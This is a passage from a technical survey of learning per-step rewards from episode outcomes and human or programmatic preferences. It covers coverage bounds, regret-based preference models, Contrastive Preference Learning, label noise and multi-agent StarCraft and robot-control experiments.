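$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{P_\pi(h,s,a)}{P_\mu(h,s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)=\max_\tau\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}.$$

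A large coefficient means poor coverage. If $C_{\text{sa}}=2$, the new policy visits no state–action pair more than twice as often as the data policy did. $C_{\text{sa}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{traj}}$, because the probability of a pair is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that pass through it.

$C_{\text{traj}}$ can be far larger than $C_{\text{sa}}$. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of 20 steps, and the state is just the step number. The data policy presses at random, and the new policy always presses left. Half the data at each step are left presses, so $C_{\text{sa}}=2$. But the data policy presses left 20 times in a row only once in 1,048,576 episodes on average, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,048,576. Each additional step doubles $C_{\text{traj}}$ and leaves $C_{\text{sa}}$ unchanged.

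This works only because different trajectories pass through the same states. If the state recorded every earlier press, there would be only one way to reach each state, and the two coefficients would be equal. The same is true of a language model when each token is an action, because its state is the whole text so far.

### Learning step rewards from totals

A learner that sees only the total for each trajectory might seem to need trajectory coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that state–action coverage is enough. Their method splits the data in half. On the first half it fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, by the same least-squares regression as in return decomposition. It then attaches the fitted rewards to the second half and passes the result to any algorithm that expects a reward at every step. If total rewards lie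 between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires on the order of $H^3C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, whereas the obvious argument gives $C_{\text{traj}}/\varepsilon^2$. For the 20 buttons, $H^3C_{\text{sa}}$ is 16,000 and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about a million. For 50 buttons, they are 250,000 and about $10^{15}$. Even with step labels, learning takes a number of trajectories proportional to $C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, so outcome labels increase this number by at most a polynomial factor in $H$.

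The proof has to rule out errors that cancel in the data but not under the new policy. Suppose every trajectory passes through a town, arriving by road A or B and leaving by road C or D. The data policy chooses its exit without regard to how it arrived, so all four routes occur. If the fitted rewards get every total right but overvalue A by 3, they must undervalue both C and D by 3, and so must overvalue B by 3. The errors then cancel on every route. With 20 such towns in a row, the new policy may follow a route that isn't in the data, and the fitted total for that route will still be right.

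In general, the errors before and after a given state vary independently under the data policy. If their sum is nearly always small, neither part can vary much, so the error accumulated on the way to a state is nearly the same however the agent got there. Such errors are close to potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policies are optimal. States where the errors do vary must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often. Adding up this risk over the steps gives a polynomial in $H$ instead of an exponential. Jia and colleagues call this result the change of trajectory measure lemma.

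The basic method needs good coverage of every policy that the final algorithm might choose, since the choice isn't known in advance. A pessimistic version needs good coverage only of the best policy. It estimates each policy's value using the least favourable model that still fits the data, so a policy that enters poorly covered states gets a low estimate.

### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie work out the exact power of $H$ for a pessimistic method of this kind. They assume that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so a trajectory's return is at most $H$, and that each trajectory has one noisy label whose mean is its return. In these units, the earlier pessimistic method needs order $H^5/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Ren and Xie prove that order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is enough when $C_{\text{sa}}$ is constant, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic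 factors.

In each round, their algorithm searches for the step rewards and value function that make the current policy look worst relative to the data policy. It penalises candidates that do not match the observed totals or that violate the Bellman equation. It then shifts the policy towards actions to which this value function assigns high values.

The lower bound comes from a problem as simple as the row of buttons. At each step one action is worth $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the data policy picks between them at random. The label is either $H$ or 0, and the probability of $H$ is the return divided by $H$, so each episode gives one biased coin flip. Choosing the better action at one step raises that probability by only $\Delta/H$, which takes about $H^2/\Delta^2$ episodes to detect. A policy that is wrong at a fixed share of the steps loses return of order $H\Delta$.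 Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$ makes $\Delta$ of order $\varepsilon/H$, so the number of episodes needed is of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

If each step produced its own coin flip, the learner would see a difference of $\Delta$ directly and need only order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Other problems are harder for step labels, and Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The worst case for a single label per episode therefore requires at most a factor of $H$ more episodes than the worst case for step labels. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, doubling the episode length multiplies the number of episodes required by 16 for outcome labels and by at least 8 for step labels.

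### Comparisons and the range of returns

Jia and colleagues extend their result to Bradley–Terry comparisons, again assuming state–action coverage. They also analyze DPO, assuming deterministic transitions and a class of policies that includes the best one. For language models the improvement disappears, because state–action coverage and trajectory coverage are the same when the state is the whole text. The improvement can matter in robotics, where different trajectories lead to the same state.

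Learning from comparisons adds a factor to the error bound that learning from total rewards does not. If returns lie between 0 and $V$, the bound of Jia and colleagues includes $Ve^{2V}$, so the number of comparisons it requires grows with $V^2e^{4V}$. They regard some form of exponential growth as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, when one trajectory scores 5 more than another, the judge prefers it 99.3 per cent of the time. When it scores 6 more, the figure is 99.8 per cent, so it takes hundreds of labels to tell the two gaps apart.

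The comparison theorem of Ren and Xie has a milder version of this factor. The number of comparisons that suffices is of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ multiplied by $1+1/\alpha_C$. Writing $k$ for the inverse temperature of the Bradley–Terry model, they define

$$\alpha_C=\frac{k^2}{2}\,\min_{|w|\le H}\frac{e^{kw}}{(1+e^{kw})^2}.$$

The fraction is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of $w$. It is smallest at the widest possible gap, $w=H$, so $\alpha_C$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-kH}$. With $k=1$ the multiplier grows as follows.

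| Widest gap in return | Chance of preferring the better trajectory | Multiplier $1+1/\alpha_C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 302 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 44,000 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 970 million |

A noisier judge, with a smaller $k$, avoids the exponential growth but makes every label less informative. The multiplier is lowest when $kH$ is about 2.4, where it is about $4.6H^2$. The guarantee therefore requires at least order $H^6/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons if returns can span the whole range from 0 to $H$. Ren and Xie describe the $H^4$ dependence as preserved "up to preference-model constants", but those constants depend on $H$.

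These figures may be too pessimistic. They are upper bounds, with no matching lower bound for comparisons, and they allow for the widest possible gap in every pair. If most pairs are close, their labels contain more information than $\alpha_C$ implies. This is a reason to compare trajectories of similar quality, where a judge's choices are least predictable.

### When every step must succeed

All these bounds assume that the goal is a sum of step rewards. Suppose instead that the 20 buttons are a combination lock: one button is right at each step, and the episode succeeds only if all 20 presses are right. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is still 2. Ren and Xie prove that for such problems, whatever the learner does with $n$ random trajectories, its expected shortfall in the worst case is at least

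$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

With $H=20$ this is 1/8 at $n=262{,}144$, so guaranteeing an error below 1/8 requires more than 262,144 trajectories. Each extra step doubles that number. With step labels, one trajectory would be enough, since each label would show whether the button pressed was the right one.

Fitting an additive score to win–loss labels does not solve this problem. Among 262,144 random episodes, the chance of at least one success is about 22 per cent, and without a success there is no win to compare with a loss. Each failed episode rules out only one of about a million combinations, so the data would contain too little information for a different model to help. If a success did occur, the fit would work well on this lock, because comparing the win with the losses would raise the reward for every correct press.

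Once successes are common, the additive score can favour near misses, as described earlier. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99 per cent of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right only 37 per cent of the time. Emadi proposes training on the sum at first, because it is easier to learn, and moving towards the product as the policy improves.

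The exponential bound depends on the data policy as well as the task. If the data policy pressed the right button 90 per cent of the time, it would open the lock in 12 per cent of episodes, and $C_{\text{traj}}$ for the best policy would be about 8 instead of a million. A learner that starts from a policy with a reasonable success rate therefore avoids the exponential bound.

Ren and Xie also look for learnable outcomes that fall between a sum and a combination lock. They define a coefficient $\kappa$ that compares the difference between two sets of step rewards with the difference between the outcomes they produce. Under further conditions on how the step rewards combine, the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to $\kappa$ and to a similar coefficient for the Bellman equation. For the lock with random data, $\kappa$ is at least 524,288.

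### How far back an outcome reaches

A step can also be hard to judge simply because so much happens after it. Suppose a partial solution is either sound or flawed, and each later step changes one into the other with probability 0.1. A sound start 20 steps before the end raises the chance of success by only $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2 percentage points. Emadi generalises this with a contraction coefficient $\eta$, the largest share of the statistical difference between two situations that can survive one step. It is 0.64 in this example. To tell a good step from a bad one at a distance of $d$ steps from the end, with total error probability at most $e$, a test needs at least

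$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-e)^2}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta_0^2}$$

outcomes, where $\Delta_0^2$ measures how much the step changed the situation at the time. The formula applies when the denominator is at most 1.

With $\eta=0.9$ and $\Delta_0^2=0.1$, a million outcomes give usable information about steps up to about 110 before the outcome. With $\eta=0.7$, the limit is 32 steps. More data help little, since doubling the number of outcomes at $\eta=0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps. Some value networks trained on outcomes give nearly the same estimate to all early steps. Emadi argues that this may be the best possible response to the data, not a fault in training. An intermediate check shortens the distance between earlier steps and the next feedback. If every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks work best for the hardest step.

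Emadi explains that this result is compatible with the polynomial bounds because it concerns problems where coverage worsens exponentially with the horizon, which the results of Jia and colleagues exclude. The lower bound also applies to a test that uses only final outcomes, and a learner that recognises the intermediate states can do better. In the example, 1,000 episodes would give an estimate of the 1.2-point difference in success with a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to be useful. But if half the episodes are sound and half flawed at each step, a learner could use the same 1,000 to estimate how often each step turns a sound episode into a flawed one, or the reverse. Multiplying the 20 estimates together gives the difference to within about 10 per cent of its size.

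An early mistake that barely changes the chance of success is hard to detect because its signal is weak, but it also does little harm.

### Advantages and action values as step rewards

Some methods for language models label a step by the share of sampled completions that succeed. The program can reward each step with its action value $Q^\mu$ or its advantage $A^\mu$, where $\mu$ is the policy that writes the completions. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is a sound reward for any $\mu$, however poor, but that the action value is not always sound.

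If a policy $\pi$ collects the advantage $A^\mu$ at each step until the episode ends, its expected total is exactly $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$, where $J$ is the expected return. This is the performance difference lemma. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, a policy that maximises the expected total advantage also maximises the expected return. The advantage is the original reward shaped with the potential $V^\mu$. The action value does not subtract $V^\mu(s)$, so summing it counts the same future success again at every step leading to it.

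Jia and colleagues show the failure in a task with two steps. The first step leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. In b the agent can earn 1 or 0, and in c it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes to b and takes the worse action in either state.

| Route, with the better second action | True return | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
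| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of action values goes through c and loses a third of the available return. The sum of advantages matches the true return on both routes, because $\mu$ earns 0.

The same distinction applies to implicit rewards. The running sum of log-ratios estimates a value, so using it as the reward at each step would repeat this mistake. The individual log-ratios are advantages, so using them avoids it.

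A sound reward can still give a very weak signal at early steps. On the combination lock with random presses, the advantage of the correct first press is about one millionth, while that of the correct last press, after 19 correct ones, is one half. Errors in the estimates also add up over the episode. The bound on the final loss includes the term $2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient for all policies and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the mean squared error of the estimated advantages. With 20 steps, $C=2$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 per step, this term is 0.57 on a task whose total reward is at most 1.

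### Learners that explore, and teams

An agent that collects its own data can improve its coverage. Ren and Xie report that *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Fan Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best single data distribution could cover all policies at once. The algorithm is optimistic, meaning it tries policies that might be good given what it has seen so far. Chen and colleagues also prove that in some problems outcome labels require exponentially more episodes than step labels, so exploration does not always remove the difficulty.

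Coverage is harder to achieve with several agents. If five agents each choose at random among ten actions, any particular joint action turns up on average once in 100,000 tries, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ for the team is 100,000 after a single step. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Natalia Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that in games where each agent has its own reward, data covering only the equilibrium policies are not enough to find an equilibrium from comparisons. The data must also cover deviations by any one agent while the others keep to their policies. Otherwise the learner can't tell whether deviating would increase that agent's reward.

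For five units with ten actions each, that means 46 joint actions in a given state (the equilibrium and nine deviations for each unit), far fewer than the 100,000 possible. But an equilibrium may be a poor result for a team. In the earlier game, where attacking together scores 8 and attacking alone scores −20, both units waiting is an equilibrium worth 0. Data on that choice and its single deviations would show that neither unit should attack alone, but would not cover attacking together.

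### What the theorems assume

The polynomial guarantees assume that the set of candidate rewards includes the true one. For the earlier door with two levers, a million more comparisons would still leave the best fit at 50 per cent. Ren and Xie allow for small errors in the value functions, but these add terms that do not shrink with more data. One term is of order $H\sqrt{\varepsilon_F}$, where $\varepsilon_F$ is the mean squared error of the best available value function. With 20 steps and $\varepsilon_F=0.01$, $H\sqrt{\varepsilon_F}$ is 2, on a scale from 0 to 20. Their algorithm must also find the best combination of reward and value function in each round, and training a neural network is not guaranteed to find it.

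For comparisons, the theorems also assume that the data policy generates both trajectories independently and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known, finite inverse temperature. IMAP doesn't meet these assumptions, because its stored battles come from a policy that keeps changing, it deliberately pairs wins with losses, and its program never mislabels a pair. A judge that never errs corresponds to an infinite $k$, where $\alpha_C$ is zero and the theorems guarantee nothing. People do make mistakes, but the theorems assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference between two sums of step rewards. If people judge clips in some other way, more labels will make the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

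## Studies of people: what a preference between trajectories expresses

When people prefer one clip of an agent to another, they may be comparing how much reward the agent received in each clip or how well it acted. These can differ, because a good action may bring reward only after the clip ends. Most methods assume that people compare reward. If people judge the actions instead, the values fitted to each step don't represent the reward at that step.

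### Reward earned or mistakes made

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge adds up the rewards within each clip, a sum known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that judges respond to regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best possible play. The two accounts are

$$P_{\text{return}}(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_A r_t-\sum_B r_t\Big), \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)\big),$$

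$$\text{regret}(A)=\sum_A\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the judge's own reward, and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best policy for that reward. Regret is therefore the negative sum of the advantages, and it is zero if every action in the clip was optimal. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discount, regret simplifies to $V^*(s_0)-\sum r_t-V^*(s_T)$.

Suppose each move costs 1 and an agent starts five moves from its goal. In the first clip it makes two moves towards the goal, and in the second it makes two moves away. Both clips earn −2, so the partial-return account predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret, but the second leaves the agent seven moves from the goal, so its regret is $-5+2+7=4$. The regret account therefore predicts that a judge will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

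The partial-return and regret accounts also treat luck differently. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and has one chance in a thousand of paying 100 loses 0.9 on average, so buying it has a regret of 0.9 even if it wins, whereas the partial return of a winning ticket is 99. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) adds a third account, the change in expected return. This account applies the simplified regret formula, with its sign reversed, even to random tasks, so it favours the winning ticket, as partial return does.

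All three accounts agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. The choice of account therefore matters most for short clips and random environments.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward with the correct optimal policies, even if the judge never errs and episodes vary in length. Comparisons based on partial return can fail in either case, as the earlier examples of gambles and constant shifts showed. But under the regret account, the extra information comes from the judge, who must already know which actions are best. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is less realistic when the judge has little expertise.

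### The delivery experiment

To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task was to guide a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move cost 1, or 2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1. The researchers explained these rewards as sums of money and let people practise driving. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

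Of the 143 participants, the team excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The other 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons. The table gives the average loss on comparisons that the team held out from fitting.

| Account | Loss |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 |

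The mix has separate weights for the value of the starting state, the reward earned and the value of the final state. Scaled so that the weight on reward is 1, the fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Regret requires −1, 1 and 1, while partial return requires 0, 1 and 0. People clearly cared about where the van ended up in a clip, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as regret requires.

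No account predicted individual answers well. With a loss of 0.573, the model typically gave the actual answer a probability of 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. The losses were high partly because participants could answer "same", and even a perfectly predicted tie has a loss of 0.693. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference.

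The team then fitted rewards to the answers and scored the resulting policies on a scale where random play gets 0 and the best play gets 1. With all the comparisons, both accounts produced policies that scored above 0.9. With subsets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret account reached that level more often.

The largest difference came from the first 1,437 comparisons, which gave a score of 0.999 under the regret account and −12.7 under partial return. The two clips in each of these pairs had the same number of moves, so under partial return the labels could not determine the penalty for a move. Knox and colleagues then collected more comparisons to help the partial-return learner, including clips in which the episode ended early. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the partial-return score fell back to −12.7. The low score therefore reflects the undetermined penalty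 more than how people judge. On 100 new maps with the same rewards, the difference between the accounts was not statistically significant.

The experiment favours regret only for short clips of a simple task whose rewards the participants had learned. In simulations, the two accounts did about equally well on clips of 20 moves when each learned from error-free labels generated by that account. Because moves in the delivery task had no random effects, the data also cannot distinguish regret from the change in expected return.

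The regret account assumes that judges know the true value of the final state. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) replaces this with the value the judge expects, which may be wrong. *SP3O* (2026) also proposes a model between partial return and regret, which requires the judge to know less about how the environment works. Knox and colleagues had earlier tried a model that adds the true value of the final state to the reward and ignores the value of the start state. When they learned from the human comparisons, regret worked at least as well as this model for every size of data set.

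### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return will fit the best policy's advantages and treat them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does no harm when the advantages are exact, because they equal the original reward shaped with the ideal potential. The best action in every state then earns 0, so the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal. In the paper's simulations, agents learned faster from these advantages than from the original reward.

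Learned advantages are approximate, and the best action in a state may not get exactly 0. In the example with the goal five moves away, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. Comparisons of equal-length clips allow the model to add 1.5 to both, giving 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping forward and back then earns a total of 1 each time, so an agent that maximises its total will never reach the goal. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state will still go straight there.

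A negative error instead encourages the agent to end an episode that it should continue. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations, and the two ways of using the learned function performed differently in 75 of them. In 73 of those, the sign of the function's total over the most profitable loop correctly predicted which way would do better. The prediction favoured treating the function as a reward if the total was positive and the best policy never ends the episode, or if the total was negative and the best policy ends it.

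Subtracting the highest value in each state fixes the problem, but could change the optimal policies if people judge by partial return. Extending finished clips with dummy steps that earn 0 is safer, but only a partial fix. In the simulations, this moved the highest values closer to 0. The extension relies on people seeing no value in the time after an episode ends, which may be false if finishing early frees the agent for other work.

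Knox and colleagues interpret the training of chatbots in the same way. Developers commonly fit a score to single replies and then train the model to maximise it for each reply, ignoring later turns. Ignoring later turns is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the reply's effect on later turns, provided that the judges considered that effect.

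### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, build the regret account into the training method. As with log-ratios, a policy's log-probabilities can stand for advantages. The method, CPL, adds a bonus for randomness in place of a reference policy, which gives $A^*(s,a)=\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Substituting this into the regret account gives a loss for a preferred clip $A$ and a rejected clip $B$:

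$$\ell_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_A\gamma^t\beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_B\gamma^t\beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

This method trains the policy directly, without a reward model or a value function. Adding a constant to every advantage is no longer possible, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited regret-based comparisons the method recovers the optimal policy. The clips can start in different states, because the account assumes that judges have already allowed for where each clip starts and ends. The delivery data suggest that people allow for only about half of the difference in starting states, and the loss has no separate term to correct for the rest.

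With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has tried. CPL therefore multiplies the rejected clip's sum by a number below 1. Suppose the preferred clip's sum is −2 and the rejected clip's is −4, a gap of 2. Multiplying the rejected sum by 0.5 reduces the gap to 0. If both sums rise by 1, the original gap stays at 2 but the adjusted gap grows to 0.5, so policies that stay close to the recorded actions now get a lower loss.

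Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step clips and labels computed from a trained expert's values. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat the earlier methods on five tasks when the policy received the simulator's state. When the policy received images, CPL performed about as well as a method that learned a reward and then a policy, and it trained 1.6 times faster. Because the labels were computed to follow the regret account, these results test the training method, not whether the account describes human judgement.

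In a smaller test, Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots to train a model, which then labelled many more pairs. CPL beat the same reward-learning method on three of four data sets, but on the fourth it scored 48 to the other method's 72. The team suspects that the one person who labelled the clips for the fourth set followed a rule planned in advance.

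### Training the judge instead of the model

If people don't judge trajectories the way an algorithm assumes, designers can also change how they ask people for preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery task, aiming to change how people report their preferences without changing what they value.

The first experiment displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, with about 40 people in each group. Each display moved people's answers towards the account of preference based on that figure. This shows only that such influence is possible, because in practice nobody has the true reward needed to calculate the figures.

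Next they taught people to calculate either regret or partial return, with ten people per group. Both groups' answers followed the quantity they had learned more closely than an untrained group's did. Rewards fitted to the regret group's answers led to better policies, while those fitted to the partial-return group's answers led to worse ones, which the team attributes to the ambiguities in partial return. When people trained on the delivery task and then judged a different game, only the partial-return training still had a significant effect on their answers. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating, and it also had less room for improvement because untrained people already judged roughly by regret.

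The easiest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version with random tunnels, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to elicit the change in expected return, but it significantly increased agreement with regret instead.

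The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, although answers from one person are not independent. The researchers also taught everyone the rewards beforehand, so the experiments can't show whether such training would distort the judgement of someone who brings their own goals to a task.

### Ties, cycles and disagreement

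The regret model compares a different quantity but keeps the logistic curve, which gives no probability to a tie. Training can still use a tie by labelling it as half a win for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) instead uses two older extensions that treat a tie as a third answer. In Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, a clip whose score is higher by $d$ wins with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$ and loses with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha=1.6$, the chance of a tie is 66 per cent when the scores are equal, 37 per cent at a gap of 2 and 3 per cent at a gap of 5.

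*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the plain model often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps and that a loss that accounts for ties brings those gaps close to zero. Evidence from people has been harder to get, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no human-labelled data with ties. A tie can also mean that the judge couldn't decide, so the delivery experiment offered "can't tell" as a separate answer and excluded it from the analysis.

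Cyclic preferences are harder to model. Suppose a judge prefers the faster of two robots if the difference in speed is large, and otherwise the smoother one. Robot A is fast and jerky, C is slow and smooth, and B is in between. The judge prefers B to A and C to B because they are smoother, but A to C because it is much faster. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and with equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three robots the same score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes human cycles to this kind of switch between criteria.

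Replacing people with a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee consistent labels either. If a judge prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time, any preference model that gives each item a single score and the same random noise implies that A beats C at least 80 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more violations of this rule than chance could explain in every combination of language model and data set it tested.

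Pooling answers from several people can also hide what each of them wants. If half the judges always choose the fast route and half always choose the safe one, the pooled labels look the same as those from judges with no preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify such groups and that rankings of three or more items are necessary. More careful labelling can reduce some of the disagreement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotation alone gave 81 per cent agreement on objective questions and 76 per cent on subjective ones. Combining it with language-model annotation raised these figures to 93 and 84 per cent.

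Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish people who disagree from people who have no opinion or form one on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from ratings of language-model content, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They accept that choosing A in 75 per cent of contexts can express a real but weak preference. But the order in which the options appeared could produce the same percentage, and a Bradley–Terry model would fit both cases equally well.

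Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and justify their choices. In 200 cases the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and participants did not notice 91 per cent of these swaps. The page did not show the two responses side by side, so people may have forgotten which one they chose. The result casts doubt on their explanations more than on their original choices.

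Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the average score gap in a small model, while halving it in a larger model took 33 per cent. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model explains why the gap can shrink with little loss of accuracy. A true gap of 2 gives the better response an 88 per cent chance of winning, and reversing one label in six at random lowers this to 75 per cent. The fitted gap falls to 1.1, but the better response still scores higher.

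Errors concentrated on close pairs did much more damage. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the small model's choice changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent when Wu reversed the clearest pairs. Close comparisons are the most informative in theory, but they help only if the judge can perceive the difference.

### Labels without a judge

A program that ranks finished episodes by a measured outcome avoids these psychological problems. It applies the same criterion every time, and its rankings contain no cycles because they come from numbers. If the episodes start in the same state and involve no chance, it also doesn't matter whether we interpret its labels as partial return or regret.

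But every flaw in the measurement carries over into the labels. A program that relied on the robot vacuum's camera would always rank covering up dirt as highly as removing it, and there would be no disagreement between judges to reveal the mistake. The labels also favor an agent that won by luck, whereas a person asked which agent made better decisions could choose the one that lost.

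## Experiments in simulated control and team games

Simulators let researchers test learned rewards against a known score. A simulator can usually give a reward at every step, for example for each hit on an enemy. In these experiments, researchers withhold the step rewards during training, so the learner receives only the final result. They then score the trained agents on that same result.

These experiments make it easy to compare methods, but the labels contain no mistakes, and the outcome used to rank the episodes is also the final score. Success therefore shows that a method can turn a correct outcome into useful step rewards, but not that it can cope with mistaken labels or a flawed measure of success.

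### The test environments

In SMACv2, two small armies fight in the video game StarCraft II, and a separate agent controls each unit on one side. Starting positions and unit types vary at random between battles. The armies belong to one of three factions (Protoss, Terran or Zerg). In a "10 versus 11" battle, the learning team is outnumbered by one. The game can reward damage and kills as they happen, but Bui and colleagues turned these rewards off when they tested IMAP, their method for learning local rewards from outcomes. The team received only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. SMACLite is a lightweight environment with similar battles.

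MAMuJoCo divides the body of one simulated robot among several agents. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has six agents that each control one joint, and Hopper, a one-legged jumper, has three. Each agent observes only its own part of the body and the parts next to it. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the learner receives the total return at the end.

### What each part of IMAP adds

Bui and colleagues trained every method for 10 million steps with five random seeds. Four of the methods form a sequence, starting with the simplest, PPO trained on the terminal outcome alone. The second fits an explicit reward model to comparisons of finished episodes and gives every agent the team's advantage. The third replaces the explicit model with Q/V residuals but still uses the team's advantage. The fourth is the full IMAP method, which gives each agent its own advantage. The table gives win rates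 for SMACv2 and returns for the robots.

| Task | Terminal outcome only | Explicit reward | Q/V, shared advantage | Q/V, local advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss 5 versus 5 | 0% | 27.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| Protoss 10 versus 10 | 0% | 21.4% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
| Zerg 10 versus 11 | 4.6% | 8.7% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| Average of all nine SMACv2 scenarios | 9.8% | 22.3% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Hopper | 189 | 296 | 296 | 361 |
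| HalfCheetah | 1,824 | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |
| Reacher | −489 | −358 | −317 | −182 |
| Swimmer | 16.3 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 34.0 |

In SMACv2, the explicit reward adds about 12 points to the average win rate, the Q/V rewards add another 8, and the local advantages add 2, so more than nine-tenths of the gain comes before the local split. The local gain is positive in all nine scenarios, ranging from 0.5 to 3.7 points, but it is no more than twice its standard error in any single scenario. Its average of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is probably real, though small.

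Local advantages matter more for the robots in MAMuJoCo than for the units in SMACv2. In Hopper, the Q/V rewards were no better than the explicit reward until each agent had its own advantage. In Reacher, giving each agent its own advantage improved results more than either of the other two changes. One possible reason for the difference is that similar units in SMACv2 share a policy network, while each agent in MAMuJoCo has its own. A shared network combines the agents' separate signals into one set of parameters.

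Even with good Q/V rewards, performance depended on how the method used them to train the policy. An online version of Inverse Preference Learning, which trains the policy to imitate actions weighted by their learned advantages, averaged only 16.2 per cent in SMACv2, less than PPO achieved with the explicit reward.

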